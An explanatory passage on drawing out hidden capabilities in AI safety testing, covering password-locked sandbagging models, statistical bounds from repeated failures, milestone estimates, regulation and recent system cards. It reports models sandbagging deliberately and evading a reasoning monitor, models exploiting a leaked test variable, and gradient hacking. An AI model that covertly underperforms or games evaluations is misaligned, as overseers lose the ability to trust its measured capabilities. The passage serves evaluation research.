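One objection to these trials is that the hiding is artificial. Redwood Research notes that developers designed all the models in such trials to underperform, and that a model that came to sandbag by itself might respond differently to training. A password-locked model follows a simple, trained-in rule. Other models might have to work out when to hold back and how to avoid getting caught. If they did this in writing, an auditor might read it, which would make them easier to detect than Cedar. But they might also adapt to the auditor's methods, which Cedar could not do.

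Fine-tuning on demonstrations could fail against such a model in a way that password locks don't reproduce. During training, the model predicts text that somebody else wrote, but in the test it writes its own. Redwood Research points out that models may be able to distinguish the two. A model could then predict the demonstrations as well as it can during training and underperform again when it writes its own text. One remedy is to mix the model's own text with human additions at unpredictable points in the demonstrations, so that the model can't tell which words a person wrote.

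Locked skills may also be easier to bring out than skills a model has picked up incidentally, because Greenblatt and colleagues specially trained most of the strong models on the task before making the locks. To check whether the locks were fragile because they had been added late, they trained tiny models, with 18 million weights, to apply simple functions to lists of numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards. The number was still small, but the result may not hold for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

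#### Varied kinds of hiding

Redwood Research responds to the objection that these trials are artificial by arguing that training should remove underperformance, whatever caused it, if underperforming raises the training loss and stopping is a simple change. Fine-tuning removes refusals after very few examples, perhaps for the same reason. A handful of successful trials on models that hide skills in different ways would be fairly strong evidence for this argument, and it would then matter less how closely the trials resemble a real case.

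Researchers have begun to vary how the capability is hidden. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes four ways of locking a skill in three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights: prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking. Interventions on the models' internal activity recovered the skill in the cases where the paper's theory predicted they would. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) covers five set-ups, including a model trained by reinforcement learning to underperform when it saw a cue that it was being evaluated. The technique reached its limit with circuit breaking. It also needs about 40 pairs of recordings of the model's activity in honest and sandbagging states, and an outside auditor may have no honest state to record.

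These results weaken the objection but don't refute it. If the argument from simplicity is right, the kind of lock should make little difference to training. It made a large difference to some other techniques, since activation steering failed where fine-tuning succeeded, and circuit breaking defeated methods that had worked on plainer locks. The reply therefore supports fine-tuning on good demonstrations of the task much better than it supports prompting or interventions on a model's internal activity. The trials also covered only locks that researchers thought of and knew how to make.

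Testers learn more from an artificial trial when a technique fails than when it succeeds. If reinforcement learning can't recover a skill the model is known to have, it has a weakness that could also affect an ordinary test. If it does recover the skill, testers still have to argue that a natural case would be no harder.

#### Sandbagging in the trial itself

Another limit arises if the model in the trial is capable enough to interfere. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could resist fine-tuning by influencing how training changes its weights, which researchers call gradient hacking. The trial needs a model that does this as well as it can. But the model could hide the ability by performing badly when asked to demonstrate it, and the developer would conclude that it can't resist training this way. Checking whether the model had held back would require another trial, with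 the same problem. Redwood Research regards the strategy as speculative and thinks it would take advanced skills, including insight into the model's own workings. It is hardly a concern for the models of 7 billion weights used in most of these experiments, but it would become one if developers ran the trials on their most capable models, which they most need to understand.

#### Ceilings that nobody has seen

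A trial can show only that a technique recovers performance up to a level the researchers have already observed. Suppose they lock a skill at 60% because they have seen the model score 60%. If the model could reach 80% in some way that nobody has found, a technique that restores 60% will appear to have recovered everything. This can happen, as with Oak, which scored more than 20 points lower with its password than with one demonstration, a better technique that happened to be available.

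Redwood Research gives the example of a model that learns as it works by updating an internal memory. Its developer might train it on tasks that last for days, and the model might turn out to be able to learn over a month, even though no training covered so long a period. If the model hid this ability, the developer might have no training method that could bring it out. Researchers also couldn't build a locked version to practise on, because they would first have to get the model to show what it can do over a month.

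## From repeated failure to a bound on risk

Suppose a tester has used the best help she has on one dangerous task, and the model has still failed in all ten of its runs. Its success rate may be zero, or it may be just low enough for ten failures to be unsurprising. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

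$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has had a given side effect. The limit is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred. For more than about 30 runs, it is close to $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

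A few failures therefore rule out very little. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, one agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. An agent that can solve a task one time in ten has a 43% chance of failing it in all eight runs. Two modified versions of the agent then made eight more runs between them on each of the 83 tasks and solved seven of them at least once.

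Pooling failures across tasks picked for having no successes gives a limit that is too low. Eight failed runs on each of 83 such tasks make 664 failures, and $3/664$ is 0.45%. But 10 of the 664 new runs on these tasks succeeded, a rate of 1.5%. The paper does not attribute these successes to the modifications, and some regression to the mean was to be expected given how the tasks were picked. The formula is valid for a task, or a group of tasks, that the tester chose before seeing the results.

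### From one attempt to a hundred

Knowing the limit on the chance that one attempt succeeds reveals little about what a persistent user could achieve. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts will succeed.

A tester who has watched a model fail a hundred times cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a 95% chance that it will succeed at least once in the next hundred attempts. More testing doesn't lower this limit if the number of later attempts grows as fast. After $n$ failures, the upper limit on the chance of at least one success in $m$ further attempts is $1-0.05^{m/n}$, which is 95% whenever $m=n$. To bring it down to 1%, the tester needs about 298 failed runs for each attempt a user might make. For a hundred attempts, she needs almost 30,000 runs, which would cost about $300,000 at $10 each.

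The 95% is a limit, not a forecast. A tester who started out thinking every success rate equally likely would, after a hundred failures, put the chance of a success in the next hundred attempts at about 50%. A tester with good reasons to think the model couldn't do the task would put the chance much lower, but those reasons would have to come from something other than the hundred failures.

### Starting from prepared milestones

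Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get more out of a limited number of runs in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They tested Gemini 1.0 models on self-proliferation, meaning tasks such as acquiring resources or setting up their own infrastructure. Complete successes were rare, so the researchers divided a task into milestones that the model would have to reach in order. They started several runs at each milestone, with the earlier part of the task already done from a solution written by a person. The estimated chance of completing the whole task is the product of the success rates, where $M_i$ means reaching milestone $i$:

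$$P(\text{task})=P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}P(M_{i+1}\mid M_i).$$

Suppose a task has two milestones and the model passes each one 10% of the time, so it completes the task in 1% of runs. A hundred runs of the whole task will all fail 37% of the time, and most will end before the second milestone, so the tester learns almost nothing about it. If she instead tests each milestone a hundred times, she will see about ten successes at each. The standard error of her estimate of the completion rate falls from 1 percentage point to about 0.4.

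The product is correct only if every successful run passes through the milestones in the order given. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked this on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could do at least occasionally, so they could measure the true success rates. In one task the model had to work out who gave no present in a Secret Santa exchange, and in another it had to follow puzzles through a series of folders. The model attempted each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times, starting the later milestones from states that its own successful runs had reached.

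Højmark and colleagues scored the complete runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the model submitted the right value at every milestone in the right order. The milestone estimates agreed well with the measured rates under this rule, and only one of the ten rates fell outside its interval. Under the looser rule, only the final answer had to be right, which is usually all that matters to a user. All ten estimates were too low under this rule, and seven of the measured rates were above the estimate's 97.5% upper limit. The table gives results for six of the tasks as percentages, including those from a second method, expert selection.

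| Task | Final answer right | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Expert selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Secret Santa | 48 | 31.7 | 39.8 | 1.7 |
| Trail of puzzles | 79 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 0.4 |
| Analyse food sales | 95 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 5.5 |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 91 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 0.2 |
| Keep doubling a number | 96 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 0.4 |

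Two of the seven misses were on tasks outside this table. Both were smaller than two points and could be due to chance in the 100 complete runs. The misses on the puzzle trail and the freon problem were far too large to be explained by chance.

The estimates were too low because a model can often reach the answer by a route the milestones don't cover. If a program has three bugs, a model can fix them in six orders, but a list of milestones describes only one. The model may also skip a milestone, or do the work without submitting the intermediate result. Højmark and colleagues had picked highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, and they expect the error to be larger on complex tasks with many possible solutions. Such underestimates are dangerous in safety testing because they can make a model look safer than it is.

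### Counting how much an expert has to choose

When a model could not get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues turned to an expert. At each step the model proposes several continuations, and software sorts them from the most to the least probable according to the model. The expert takes the first one that she thinks will make progress. The further down the list she has to go, the more she has helped. Taking the option in position $i$ counts as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help, and each bit halves the estimated chance that the model would have succeeded alone. If she takes options $i_1,\dots,i_k$ over $k$ steps, the estimate is

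$$P(\text{task})\approx\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}.$$

The factor is 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. If the list went on forever, the factors would add up to 1, so they can serve as a guess at how often the useful option will be in each position.

The expert-selection estimate can be far too low because even a step the model can't get wrong halves it. In the doubling task, the model submits 1, then 2, then 4 and so on through eight milestones. It succeeded in 96% of runs, but the expert-selection estimate was 0.4%. Eight first choices would give that estimate, since $1/2^8$ is 0.39%.

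No table can convert the number of bits of help into a success rate, because tasks with different success rates can need the same number of bits. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" after finding a bug. Each extra step slightly raises the number of bits but hardly changes the success rate, so after enough of them the easy task needs as many bits as a hard one.

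The factor for a single step can also be too high. If only one of 16 proposals is useful and it happens to come first, the factor is 1/2, although the model would have chosen a useful step only about one time in 16. In the experiment, expert selection still underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, even though the average left out runs in which the expert's guidance failed. The amount of selection may help describe how much guidance the model needed, but a tester should not turn it into a probability.

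### What a failure erases

Both methods estimate the chance that one run succeeds, but a user may make many runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what the milestone method can establish about a whole campaign of attempts if the model has a "clean sheet", meaning it never passed any milestone in testing.

They represent the task as a chain of $k$ milestones that the model must pass in order. An attempt is one try at one milestone, so a run that passes two milestones and fails at the third uses three attempts. The risk depends on what happens after a failure. An intruder whose failed step sets off an alarm may lose access and have to start over. Someone writing a program on her own computer keeps every part that already works. Between these extremes are tasks with checkpoints, where a failure erases only the progress made since the last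 one.

When every failure restarts the task, the model has to pass all $k$ milestones in a row. In a campaign of $B$ attempts, this unbroken series can end at attempt $k$ at the earliest and at attempt $B$ at the latest, which leaves $B-k+1$ possible places for it. The chance of success in any one place is at most the product of the milestone success rates $p_1,\dots,p_k$, and the chance that at least one works out is at most the sum. Therefore

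$$P(\text{completion within } B \text{ attempts})\le (B-k+1)\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k.$$

If the model keeps all its progress, the $k$ successes can fall anywhere among the $B$ attempts, and the number of places rises to $\binom{B}{k}$. With $s$ segments between checkpoints, the number is $\binom{B-k+s}{s}$, which includes the other two as special cases.

A model's chance of completing a task depends heavily on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose the task has four milestones, each with a 10% success rate per attempt, and the model gets a hundred attempts in total. If each failure restarts the task, the chance of completing it is at most 0.97%. If the model keeps its progress, it needs only four successes, fewer than the ten expected on average, and the chance is over 99%.

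### Forty failures

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their bound to a result from Phuong and colleagues. On a task called "Implement paper", both Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues reported a Bayesian upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that one complete trial succeeds, but gave no guarantee for a series of attempts.

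The new calculation first asks which success rates could plausibly have produced forty failures. At 97.5% confidence, it keeps every combination of rates under which a clean sheet has at least a 2.5% chance. Among these, the product of the four rates is largest when they are equal, which gives

$$(1-p)^{40}=0.025,\qquad p=8.81\%,\qquad p^4\approx\frac{1}{16{,}600}.$$

If each failure restarts the task, the bound for $B$ attempts is $(B-3)/16{,}600$, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer search over all the plausible rates extends this to 185. If the model keeps its progress, the same forty failures hold the bound below 1% for only 10 attempts. At least four of those have to be successes, so the guarantee covers at most six failures by the user. By the formula for segments, one checkpoint halfway through the task would allow 20 attempts.

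Calculating a separate limit for each of the four milestones and multiplying them gives a much weaker result. Ten failures at a milestone give a 97.5% limit of 31%, and four such limits multiply to about one in 110. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits in this way compounds their pessimism, making the result more conservative than the stated confidence level. If all four success rates were as high as 31%, the chance of failing every attempt would be less than one in two million.

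Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also vary the number of milestones, the number of failures at each and the risk the tester will accept. The table gives the largest number of attempts the tester can certify at 97.5% confidence, using the analytic bound for full restart.

| Milestones | Failures at each | Accepted risk | Attempts, full restart | Attempts, progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1% | 15 | 6 |
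| 4 | 10 | 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 1% | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 1% | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 1% | 222,455 | 31 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 6 |

With four times as many failures, a tester can certify about 220 times as many attempts if each failure forces a full restart, but less than four times as many if the model keeps its progress. To certify a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, a tester needs about 1,200 failures under full restart and about 16 million if progress is kept. Anyone who can save their files after each success is closer to keeping all progress, so the full-restart figures seem far too optimistic for most work on a computer. They fit better where a failure alerts a defender or destroys scarce material.

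Checkpoints also affect which milestones are worth testing. At a success rate of 5% per attempt, a model needs about 20 attempts on average to pass one milestone and about 8,000 to pass three in a row. In a campaign of 1,000 attempts, the model will almost certainly get past a single milestone that has its own checkpoint, so failures recorded there offer almost no protection. The tester should put most of her runs into the segments with several milestones between checkpoints, divided about equally among those milestones.

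Steps that always succeed can reduce the number of failures needed to bound the risk if the model has to repeat them. Suppose a task has one routine step, then three difficult milestones, then two more routine steps, and every failure restarts the task. Each failure at a difficult milestone then uses at least two attempts, because the model must redo the first step. If we allow for this, certifying 100 attempts at a 1% risk requires 63 failures instead of 78.

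These certificates hold only if the tester fixes the number of runs and the acceptance rule in advance. Under this rule, she gets no certificate if there is a single success at any tested milestone. She can't discard that run and try again, because choosing which runs to keep would give her record the same fault as the 83 coding tasks.

### The assumption that the failures can't test

Without milestones, the tester would need about 61,000 complete runs, all failures, to certify 166 complete trials at the same risk and confidence. Forty short runs can replace them mostly because the tester multiplies the four rates, a step that relies on assumptions about the task and the model.

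The main assumption, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, is that the chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than the model's success rate from the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. The tester has observed only the prepared states, so her forty failures are no evidence either way.

A prepared state may be harder for the model to work from than one it would reach by itself. If a person wrote the first half of a program, the model has to understand that person's code before it can continue, whereas it would have its own plan and notes if it had written that half. In the strict-rule experiment by Højmark and colleagues, milestone rates predicted complete runs quite well, but the prepared states came from the model's own earlier runs. The result is less reassuring about states prepared by people, which are the only kind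 available to a tester whose model never passes the first milestone.

The success rate can also rise during a campaign if the model keeps notes between runs. Suppose one milestone requires a code with 20 possible values. A fresh run that guesses once will succeed 5% of the time, and 20 such runs will include at least one success 64% of the time. A model that records which codes it has tried is certain to find the right one within 20 attempts.

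#### A shared hidden factor

Even correct average success rates are not enough to bound the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a hidden factor that is present in some campaigns but not others and decides the outcome of every attempt. Suppose that one in twenty wordings of a request gets the model to complete every step, and the rest always fail. A tester who picks a new wording at random for each run is measuring a true success rate of 5% at every milestone. If she knew that rate exactly, she would multiply the rates for four milestones to get about 6 in a million and calculate a risk of 0.1% for 169 attempts.

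But a user who picks one wording at random and keeps it has a 5% chance of completing all four steps in the first four attempts. If he changes the wording after every failure, he is almost certain to finish within 169 attempts. There would still be a 13% chance that all forty test runs fail, although the certificate is supposed to be wrong at most 2.5% of the time. If the tester used the same wording for every run, there would be a 95% chance that all forty fail.

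Refusals and sandbagging are likely factors of this kind, because either can make a model fail at every milestone for the same reason. As evidence, the forty failures are then closer to a single failure than to forty independent ones. If the tester can assume nothing about how the milestones depend on each other, she can conclude only that passing all four is no more likely than passing the hardest one. Her limit on the chance of success in a single attempt at the task is then 8.8% instead of one in 16,600. Dividing the task into more milestones, which seemed effective in the table, would do little to lower that limit.

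#### Another route to the goal

The chain also leaves out any route to the goal that skips a milestone, which is why the milestone estimates were too low under the looser marking rule. A neglected route can easily carry more risk than the one the tester has measured. In the network break-in example, suppose she has correctly bounded the risk from the software route at 1% over 169 attempts. If each try at tricking an employee out of a password works 2% of the time, the model has a 97% chance of getting in within the same number of attempts. More runs at the original milestones would tighten her bound on the software route but leave this risk unmeasured. She would have to look for other routes, for instance by letting the model attempt the whole task in its own way and marking only the result. Where complete successes are rare, she would again need the many runs that the milestones were meant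 to avoid.

#### Later fine-tuning

Forty failures by one set of weights also don't limit what a different set can do. Any later training can raise the success rates above those in the test. Suppose the model's true rate is 2% at each of four milestones, which would produce forty straight failures in 45% of tests. With full restart, the bound for 169 attempts at that rate is about 0.003%. If a user fine-tunes the model and raises each rate to 20%, the product grows by a factor of 10,000 and the bound rises to 27%. A better scaffold could raise the rates as much. It could also save the model's progress after each milestone, and the tester would then have to replace the restart formula with the much weaker one for progress kept. The certificate can cover such changes only if the tester's runs already included help at least as effective as the user's, and she can't establish that from her count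 of failures.

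## Assisted testing before release in practice

In July 2025, the European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The safety and security chapter, which is for developers of the most capable models, sets an official standard for how strong a tester's help should be.

### Official rules and guidance

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises what Appendix 3.2 of that chapter requires. Developers who sign the Code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The methods should minimise under-elicitation (drawing out less than the model can do) and deception by the model during the test. They should also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects others to use it. Examples of these methods include better prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning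 and changing how much computation the model may use while answering.

Matching the help to likely attackers is close to the second premise of the argument for a ceiling. But a developer who used the best methods available in July has met the requirement even if somebody publishes a better one in September, so a ceiling would also need a margin. The Code tells signatories to include a margin for under-elicitation and later improvements in capability when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. It also lets them use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. This makes sense for a small model that can't do even the easy parts of a dangerous task, but a strong model's failure with weak help is little evidence that the risk is absent.

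The institute compared the methods eight developers had reported. It gave examples of extra computing, such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even five failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do a task.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission's powers to enforce these rules were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Signatories must also let independent outsiders evaluate their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, one for a developer who can't find a qualified evaluator and one for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies.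 The second exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark results. Fine-tuning can reverse the ranking of two models, as it did in the measurements of learning aptitude, so comparable results from unassisted tests are a poor reason to skip the outside evaluation.

Testing institutes have written more practical guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is meant to help testers measure the upper limit of models' abilities and avoid underestimating them. METR (2024), a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, published an example protocol that is also meant not to be overly conservative. According to PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks*, a machine-written summary of the accompanying guidelines, testers start with basic elicitation, look at how the model fails, then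 work on those failures.

Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 tasks, and in 25 of the failures it had a workable plan but the scaffold cut it off. A tester might call those 25 failures spurious and count them as successes, which raises the score from 40% to 65%. If longer runs would have turned only 15 of them into successes, the correct score is 55%. METR warns of this kind of overestimate in its guide. For a safety tester, overestimating a model's capabilities is less harmful than underestimating them, and the correction adds a safety margin that depends on how the model failed. The margin can't cover failures that look genuine only because nobody has thought of the right help.

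### Company frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without people. No single test measures either level directly, so OpenAI uses indicative thresholds on several tests. When the results suggest that a model is High, OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution, even if laboratory studies with people might later show that it is not. Most of the framework's safety margin comes from this early action.

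Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, put less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The notes add that the model had reached the top of many concrete tests, so the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgement calls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

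A company can also change its margin by moving the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover any significant help, but the revised version requires a model that could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and assumes that expertise is the only bottleneck that matters. Even if the new threshold describes the danger better, a model that was close to the old one may now appear to have a comfortable margin. Margins from different years are comparable only if the threshold is the same.

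Both companies test helpful-only versions of their models. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of four versions: the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained ones. Another Claude model checked the transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as calling this check "lightweight". It should catch open refusals, but a grader can easily miss a deliberate error that looks honest, as human auditors did with a locked model that imitated a smaller one.

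The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework builds a margin into the timing of tests. An alert threshold is supposed to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of evaluations, and the company tries to give the model suitable scaffolds when testing it. Outsiders need the test results to judge whether the warning comes early enough. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google often withheld results from its brief account of the Gemini 3 Pro tests, though he found several similar omissions in Anthropic's much longer card.

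### Fine-tuning an open-weight model before its release

OpenAI faced the hardest case for setting an upper bound on capabilities when it prepared to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss as an attacker might, making it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

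For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained the model as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. They then compared the trained models with models from OpenAI and other companies on tests of both kinds of risk.

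The fine-tuned models did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High in both fields. Wallace and colleagues judged that, compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might raise biological capabilities marginally but would not substantially advance the frontier. They write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

According to the model card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, did not reach High in either field even after fine-tuning with OpenAI's own advanced training methods. On most of the biology evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version without any special training. This comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, since an attacker could have fine-tuned the existing model too.

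The testers in this study gave the model unusually strong help. Few attackers could match the skill and equipment of OpenAI's training team, so the premise that the tester's help is stronger than the user's is much more believable here than in a test that only varies prompts. The team also trained the model on the dangerous subjects themselves, a precaution that Oak's case supports.

The margin is harder to judge. Wallace and colleagues bound gpt-oss partly by comparing it with o3, so any error in o3's rating also affects their conclusion. If better help during testing had shown that o3 belonged at High, gpt-oss could have scored below it and still been dangerous. The gap between the two models also has to be large enough to cover gains from later training methods. The study therefore gives good evidence about what a well-equipped attacker could have done in August 2025, but progressively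 weaker evidence about later dates.

OpenAI gave an early draft, with its procedure and preliminary results, to outside reviewers, including METR (2025). METR focused on how OpenAI had tested whether fine-tuning could raise the model to High capability. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights, and the fine-tuning experiments covered only two of the three categories in OpenAI's framework. Reviewers can find obvious weaknesses in the training this way, but they can't show that a different team would not have raised the model's capabilities further.

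### Two system cards from September 2026

Companies release most major models with a system card, which describes how they tested the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared within three weeks of each other. The two companies define their levels differently, so the table does not rank the models.

| Area | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
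|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High, not Critical | help with known weapons (CB-1), not novel ones (CB-2) |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | no indication of novel offensive capabilities |
| AI research | below High | no sustained doubling of the pace of development |

Neither company claims to have established an upper bound on what its model can do. OpenAI tried scaffolds and various prompts where it thought them relevant. It describes the results as a lower bound on what the model might do, because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could reveal further capabilities. Anthropic reports no sign of some capabilities and gives reasons to think its model lacks others.

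#### Raw and adjusted scores for GPT-6 Astra

The clearest comparison of two scores in OpenAI's card is for the biology tests. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated an adjusted score that counts each refusal as a success. On some tests, answers that were deliberately incomplete for safety also count as successes in the adjusted score.

| Test for the High level | Questions | Raw score (%) | Adjusted score (%) | Threshold (%) |
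|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 322 | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 60 | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

On the tacit-knowledge test the adjustment changed the result. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and got credit for another 16 that it declined or answered only in part. An alternative is to leave out the refused questions, as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio did in its own tests of Astra. If $c$ is the share of correct answers and $f$ the share of refusals, the two adjusted scores are

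$$c+f \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{c}{1-f}.$$

The second assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. Here it gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, also above the threshold. The first is never lower than the second, so it is safer for a tester who worries about underestimating a model.

OpenAI calls its adjusted score a "conservative upper bound" and describes the tests as a lower bound. Both descriptions can be right, because the adjustment accounts only for capabilities hidden by refusals. If Astra answered a question wrongly but would have got it right with a better prompt, both the adjusted and unadjusted scores count the answer as a failure.

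OpenAI gives no margins of error for the biology scores in its text. The adjusted score fell below the threshold on only one test, by 8.6 points. The usual formula for 108 independent questions gives a 95% margin of about nine points, so the shortfall could be due to the choice of questions, although repeated runs would narrow the margin somewhat. The threshold is also an estimate, based on the scores of 19 scientists. These uncertainties did not change OpenAI's decision, because it was already treating Astra as High based on the other three tests.

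For the Critical level, OpenAI replaced two older tests and now uses four, in all of which the model predicts the results of biological experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. OpenAI also reports results for a helpful-only version on three of them. That version did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the third, so refusals don't seem to explain the low scores. A version fine-tuned on similar experimental data would have been a stronger test, but the card's account of these tests does not include one. The thresholds are also provisional and draw on a survey of 14 outside experts.

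One of the retired tests leaked part of its answer. Each problem offered five candidate proteins, and the model was not supposed to know that exactly one worked. Some earlier versions of the model inferred this from a variable in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". Astra itself scored zero on this test, so the leak did not inflate its result.

#### Long runs against real software

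OpenAI needed a ceiling less in cybersecurity, because success is enough to show that a model has a capability. Its experts gave Astra a goal, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, and let it attack well-protected software in a laboratory. They supervised for safety and checked the results but contributed no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser that lacked some of the protections in the official release. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It also gained control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

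The security company Irregular tested Astra separately, without internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The targets and conditions differed from OpenAI's, so the two results don't contradict each other, but someone who had seen only Irregular's results could have set a limit on Astra's capabilities that it exceeded in OpenAI's long runs.

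The choice of score matters here too. In another of Irregular's tests, Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

OpenAI ruled out expert ideas, so it measured what Astra can do alone. A skilled attacker working with the model would supply ideas, steer it away from dead ends and choose promising targets. If the model had failed, the result would have been weak evidence for a bound on what it and a skilled attacker could do together.

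#### Sandbagging on request

OpenAI also tested whether it would notice Astra underperforming on purpose. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately missed, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

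Astra did this on instruction, so the experiment is no evidence that it underperformed in the capability tests. But it does make Astra's reasoning less useful for checking those tests. When GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of sandbagging, that was some assurance that a low score reflected its real ability. The same observation gives much less assurance about Astra, so testers have to rely more on fine-tuning.

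#### Weaknesses and comparisons for Claude Opus 5.5

In the executive summary of its card, Anthropic gives conclusions about dangerous capabilities instead of scores with and without help. It reports that, on novel weapons, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

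A known weakness is better evidence than an unexplained failure because it gives a reason to expect failure on other tasks that need the same skill. But it supports a bound on the model's capabilities only if users can't compensate for the weakness. For example, if a model chooses badly among its own ideas, a moderately skilled person might choose for it, and a scaffold built later might do the same.

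Comparing each model with an earlier one can hide a large cumulative gain. If each of five successive models scores two points higher than the one before, every comparison will look modest, yet the last model will be ten points above the starting level. Anthropic's list of disqualifying weaknesses helps prevent this if testers recheck each weakness with the best current help.

The "temporarily wider safety margin" that Anthropic mentions for Opus 5.5 refers to protection against jailbreaks. The company has set its classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, to block more uncertain cases while it works on reducing false alarms. This can prevent misuse of a hosted model, but it adds no margin to the capability score and would offer no protection if somebody stole the weights.

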